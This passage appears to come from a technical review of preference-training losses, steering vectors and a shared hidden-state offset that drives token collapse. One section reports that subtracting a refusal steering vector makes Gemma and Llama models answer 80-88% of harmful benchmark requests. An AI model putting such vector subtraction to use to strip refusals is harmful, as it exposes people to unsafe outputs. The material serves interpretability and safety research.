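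With the adapters, the models also wrote very poor text. The 9B model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and some of the 2B model's answers ran words together without spaces. The 9B model's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 76% to zero, while a published version of the same model with full SimPO training scored 78%. The experiment therefore identifies features that can reduce a preference loss, but it is weaker evidence about what ordinary training changes, because ordinary training doesn't usually damage the model this badly.

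Ferrao and colleagues also found that, with the adapter, the share of active features that concerned alignment fell by 44% in the 2B model and 54% in the 9B model, while the share that concerned style rose by 155% and 256%. These counts don't show whether any one feature came to respond to fewer kinds of input. Because the dictionary stayed fixed, the method can't detect a feature whose meaning narrows during training.

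### Vectors trained on pairs and on text

A steering vector is simpler than an adapter because it adds the same vector to the hidden state at every position, whatever the input. It therefore cannot be too selective about its inputs, as a feature can. Researchers can still test whether its effect carries over to new prompts, and whether training it on pairs gives a different result from training it to predict text.

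Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* for hundreds of concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees". For each concept they had 72 prompts, each with an ordinary answer and one that included the concept. They trained one set of vectors to predict the answers with the concept. They trained a second set on the pairs of answers with their own loss, reference-free preference steering (RePS), and a third with BiPO, an earlier loss that resembles DPO and uses a reference model.

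A language model judged the answers to new instructions from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three. The results for the 2B and 9B models come from one of the two layers tested in each:

| Model | Text prediction | RePS | BiPO | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 1.08 |
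| Gemma 3 12B | 1.22 | 1.23 | not tested | 1.49 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.23 | 1.27 | not tested | 1.55 |

RePS did better than text prediction, but by very little in the larger models. When Wu and colleagues used the vectors to suppress a concept instead, RePS was slightly worse in the Gemma 2 models but better in the larger Gemma 3 ones, scoring 1.04 against 0.91 at 12 billion parameters. RePS also held up better in the 12B model when users told it to ignore the restriction, scoring 0.87 against 0.73. If anything, training on pairs made the effect carry over to more situations in these larger models.

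However, RePS differs from a typical preference loss because it multiplies the preferred completion's average log-probability by a factor that depends on how unlikely the original model finds that completion. If the preferred completion, which contains the concept, has a log-probability 50 below that of the ordinary, dispreferred completion, its factor is 50, while the dispreferred completion's factor stays at 1. This makes the loss close to text prediction on the preferred completion, which may explain why the two methods gave such similar results.

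The scores are a poor guide to fluency and to failure at high strength. An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0.5 has the same harmonic mean, 1, as an answer with scores of 1, 1 and 1. For each concept, Wu and colleagues chose the strength that worked best on half of the test instructions and reported the score on the other half. This compares methods fairly, but it doesn't show how quickly each vector ruins the text beyond its best strength.

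In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) compared the vectors' internal effects for refusal alone. They took one vector from the difference between average hidden states on harmful and harmless prompts, trained a second to predict text, and trained a third on pairs with a variant of RePS. This variant is a better test of a margin loss because it scales the extra factor down so far that both completions had essentially equal weight in the Llama model.

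Adding the vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The table gives the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe answers after subtraction. Without steering, the share was below 4% in every case.

| Vector | Gemma 2 2B, JailbreakBench | Gemma 2 2B, StrongREJECT | Llama 3.2 3B, JailbreakBench | Llama 3.2 3B, StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
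| Difference of averages | 80% | 85% | 85% | 87% |
| Text prediction | 84% | 83% | 83% | 88% |
| Pairs | 80% | 82% | 81% | 87% |

The three methods were about equally effective on both sets of requests. Cheng and colleagues traced which connections between components carried each vector's effect, and found that roughly a tenth of the connections recovered 85% of it. These subnetworks overlapped by about 90% or more, and one vector's subnetwork worked well for the others. The vectors had almost the same effect even though they pointed in quite different directions, with cosines of only 0.10 to 0.42 between them.

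Some of this agreement comes from the experiment's design. Cheng and colleagues applied all three vectors at the same layer, and they used the difference-of-averages vector to generate the compliant answers to harmful prompts that they trained the other two on. Repeating the comparison with independently written answers would better test whether the methods converge.

The vectors also kept most of their effect after Cheng and colleagues set 85% to 96% of the vectors' coordinates to zero. This sparsity is not a sign of narrowness, just as it is not in weight updates. In Llama, a version of the difference-of-averages vector that kept only 9 of 3,072 coordinates worked nearly as well as the full vector on StrongREJECT, a set of requests not used to build the vector.

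Training can restrict the learned vector further, to the embedding of one new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, added invented words to the vocabulary of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained only the new embeddings on preference pairs. In early experiments, both completions became less likely and the generated text degenerated. Displacement therefore doesn't require any change to the network's layers or unembeddings. Hewitt and colleagues switched to APO-up, an anchored loss that adds a reward for raising the preferred completion above its starting probability. They report that this greatly improved stability, but give no figures.

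Some of the new words worked well outside the situations where the model learned them. Hewitt and colleagues used general instructions to train one word to mean "different from the previous answer". When they asked the model to guess a number from 1 to 9, the word made its guesses much more varied. Without the word, the model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, and had only about a 20% chance of guessing a randomly chosen number even after 100 attempts.

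Another word meant "good" by the model's own standards. Training had never included its negation, but asking for an answer that was "extremely not" this word produced answers rated 3.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.8 for "extremely". Both examples suggest that preference pairs can teach a fairly general concept. But Hewitt and colleagues did not train the same words by text prediction, so they can't attribute that generality to the preference loss.

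### A shift shared by all inputs

Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, found a learned change that is the opposite of narrow. They compared hidden states before and after preference training and split the change at each position $t$ into two parts:

$$h_t^{\text{trained}} - h_t^{\text{base}} = \bar b + r_t$$

The common-mode offset $\bar b$ is the average change in the hidden states over positions and completions, and the remainder $r_t$ is specific to each position. In each of six runs, the offsets of individual completions had a median cosine above 0.97 with their overall average. The cosines between the offsets of preferred and dispreferred completions ranged from 0.83 to 0.996. Training had therefore moved the hidden states in nearly the same direction across prompts and for both preferred and dispreferred completions.

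A shared shift can sharply lower the log-probabilities of both completions without changing the margin. Suppose at some position the preferred token has a score of 10, the dispreferred token 9 and a rare token −10. If the offset raises only the rare token's score, by 25, its score becomes 15 and it gets almost all the probability. The log-probabilities of the other two fall from −0.3 and −1.3 to −5.0 and −6.0, but the difference between them is still 1. When Li and colleagues added the offsets from four of their runs to the original models, the log-probabilities of both kinds of completion fell by 15 to 65 per token. The margin changed by only 0.2 to 2.7 on average.

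Li and colleagues mainly trained models to rank lists of four answers about driving, using a loss based on the average log-probability per token, with no reference model. For pairs, this loss is SimPO without a target margin. Llama-2-7B soon picked the best answer in 99.5% of new lists. But 89% of the probability that training took from other tokens went to one fragment, "textt", and almost every answer the model wrote repeated it.

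The same loss led to collapse in 14 of 17 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Twelve settled on a single token, and two on the forms of one word, "collision" or "crash". Some collapsed within the basic training budget of 504 steps, while others needed up to six times as long. Of the three that did not collapse, Llama-3.2-3B was tested up to six times the budget, but Phi-3-mini and Gemma-2-2B only up to three times.

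The geometric account fits the results better than the squeezing account. The squeezing account predicts that the most likely tokens gain probability, but the tokens that gained it typically started with scores 17 to 39 below the top token's, making them at least 24 million times less likely. In the geometric account, the offset favours tokens whose unembeddings align with it. Most of the tokens from the driving experiments had unusually long unembeddings, so the same movement raised their scores more.

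### Adding, hiding and removing the shift

Li and colleagues tested whether the offset causes the collapse. When they added it to the hidden states of an untrained copy of the base model, the model collapsed onto the rare token on every new prompt. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. They then removed the offset's component along the rare token's unembedding, and the model collapsed onto a different token.

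Adding a quarter of the learned offset did not make the model collapse, but adding half made the rare token the top choice at nearly all positions. Li and colleagues explain this threshold with a ratio they call the dose, which is the advantage the offset gives the rare token divided by the original model's preference for its own top token over the rare token. In the example with scores of 10, 9 and −10, the top token leads by 20 and the offset adds 25, so the dose is 1.25. In 510 snapshots from training runs, the rare token never led at most positions unless the median dose was above 1. A dose above 1 did not guarantee a collapse, since Llama-3.2-3B reached 2.75 and still wrote fairly normal text.

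The centring test subtracted the offset from the hidden states when computing the loss for dispreferred completions. As a result, shifting every hidden state towards a rare token no longer lowered those completions' scores. Llama-2 still developed a long offset, but the offset no longer favoured one token, and the model did not collapse on the driving data. However, centring alone did not make the answers good. On UltraFeedback, a reward model scored the answers of a Llama-2 model trained this way higher than the base model's on only 20% of prompts.

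Removing the offset also worked after the Llama-2 model had collapsed. Subtracting half of the offset's effect on the token scores reduced the share of degenerate answers from 100% to 0%. The model then continued text normally but did not produce answers in the required format, which it had never learned.

This last test complicates the claim that the loss is nearly insensitive to the offset. In the collapsed model, the average log-probability per token was −13.4 for preferred completions and −65.0 for dispreferred ones, a gap of 51.6. Fully removing the offset's effect raised the averages to −5.3 and −25.0 and reduced the gap to 19.7. The offset therefore accounted for more than half of the gap in the trained model, even though adding an offset to a base model hardly changes the margin. A plausible reason is that the trained model learns to counteract the offset on preferred completions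 but not on dispreferred ones. The loss would then reward the offset rather than merely fail to penalise it, which would also explain why centring prevents the collapse.

Supervised fine-tuning also produces a shared offset. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-2 only to imitate the preferred completions, its offset grew to a length of 56, compared with 92 in the collapsed model, but raised no token's score by more than 3.4. Shared offsets are therefore common in fine-tuning, and the loss influences their direction.

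Adding an NLL term only partly fixed the collapse. A Llama-2 model trained with this term on the driving data for three times the basic budget still gave 71% of the displaced probability to a single rare token, although only 2% of its answers were degenerate. Li and colleagues explain that the collapse can move to positions after the end of the answer, where the NLL term has no effect. When they also used centring and directly penalised the offset, no token received more than 20% in the four models they tried.

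### Why standard DPO did not collapse

Neither DPO nor the per-token loss determines the level of the log-probabilities, yet DPO did not cause a collapse. Li and colleagues attribute this to how soon the gradient of each loss becomes negligible. They set the cutoff where the margin, multiplied by $\beta$, reaches 5, because the gradient weight there is about 1% of its initial value. With $\beta = 0.12$, a per-token loss reaches this cutoff at a margin of 5 / 0.12 ≈ 42 per token. DPO sums the log-probabilities over the whole completion, so with $\beta = 0.1$ and 182 tokens it reaches the cutoff at only 5 / (0.1 × 182) ≈ 0.3 per token.

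They trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback pairs with several losses. The last column is the share of prompts on which a reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's:

| Loss | Training budget | Margin demanded per token | Length of offset | Dose | Repetitive or nearly empty answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token | 1× | 42 | 84 | 1.92 | 99% | 25% |
| Per-token with reference model | 1× | 42 | 79 | 1.91 | 99% | 26% |
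| SimPO | 1× | 2.4 | 114 | 0.29 | 0.7% | 7% |
| SimPO, all parameters | 3× | 2.4 | 85 | 1.29 | 80% | 7% |
| DPO | 1× | 0.3 | 14 | 0.08 | 3% | 68% |
| DPO | 3× | 0.3 | 44 | 0.12 | 1% | 66% |

Adding a reference model to the per-token loss made almost no difference, so something other than the reference model protects DPO. This also suggests another reason for BiPO's weak results, which Wu and colleagues attributed to its reference model keeping the vector's effect small. BiPO sums log-probabilities and uses $\beta = 0.1$, so at full strength it requires a margin of only about 0.4 per token on a 128-token answer, while RePS requires about 5 even when its extra factor is 1.

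The margin that a loss requires does not fully explain collapse. SimPO requires only 2.4 per token, far below the typical lead of 17.5 that the rare token had to overcome, but it still caused a collapse after longer training of all parameters. With the basic budget, SimPO's offset was longer than that of the collapsed model, and the SimPO model's answers were strings of unrelated words, without repetition. Adding SimPO's offset alone to the base model did not reproduce this, so some of the harm must come from the changes specific to each position.

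Most of these runs also started from base models, whereas developers usually do supervised fine-tuning before preference optimisation. When Li and colleagues applied the official SimPO recipe to a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model, its answers beat the starting model's on 63% of prompts after the basic training budget, but on only 34% after three times as much training. The model did not collapse in either case, but its offset grew from 33 to 77.

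Accuracy on new pairs did not reveal these problems. Across 17 Llama-2 runs on UltraFeedback, the models that ranked new pairs more accurately tended to write worse answers, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Accuracy on new pairs is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned a broad and useful preference. The correlation doesn't show that better ranking causes worse writing, because the runs used different losses.

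The offset would also complicate a direct test of how broadly a feature responds. Suppose a feature for dangerous requests has an activation of 0.2 on harmless prompts and 1.5 on harmful ones, and researchers count it as active above 1. If the offset adds 1 to every activation, the values become 1.2 and 2.5. The feature now seems to respond to both kinds of prompt, although it separates them as well as before. An offset in the other direction could make the feature seem narrower or switch it off. Researchers would therefore need to compare activations with and without the shared offset, and check whether any narrowing remains without it.
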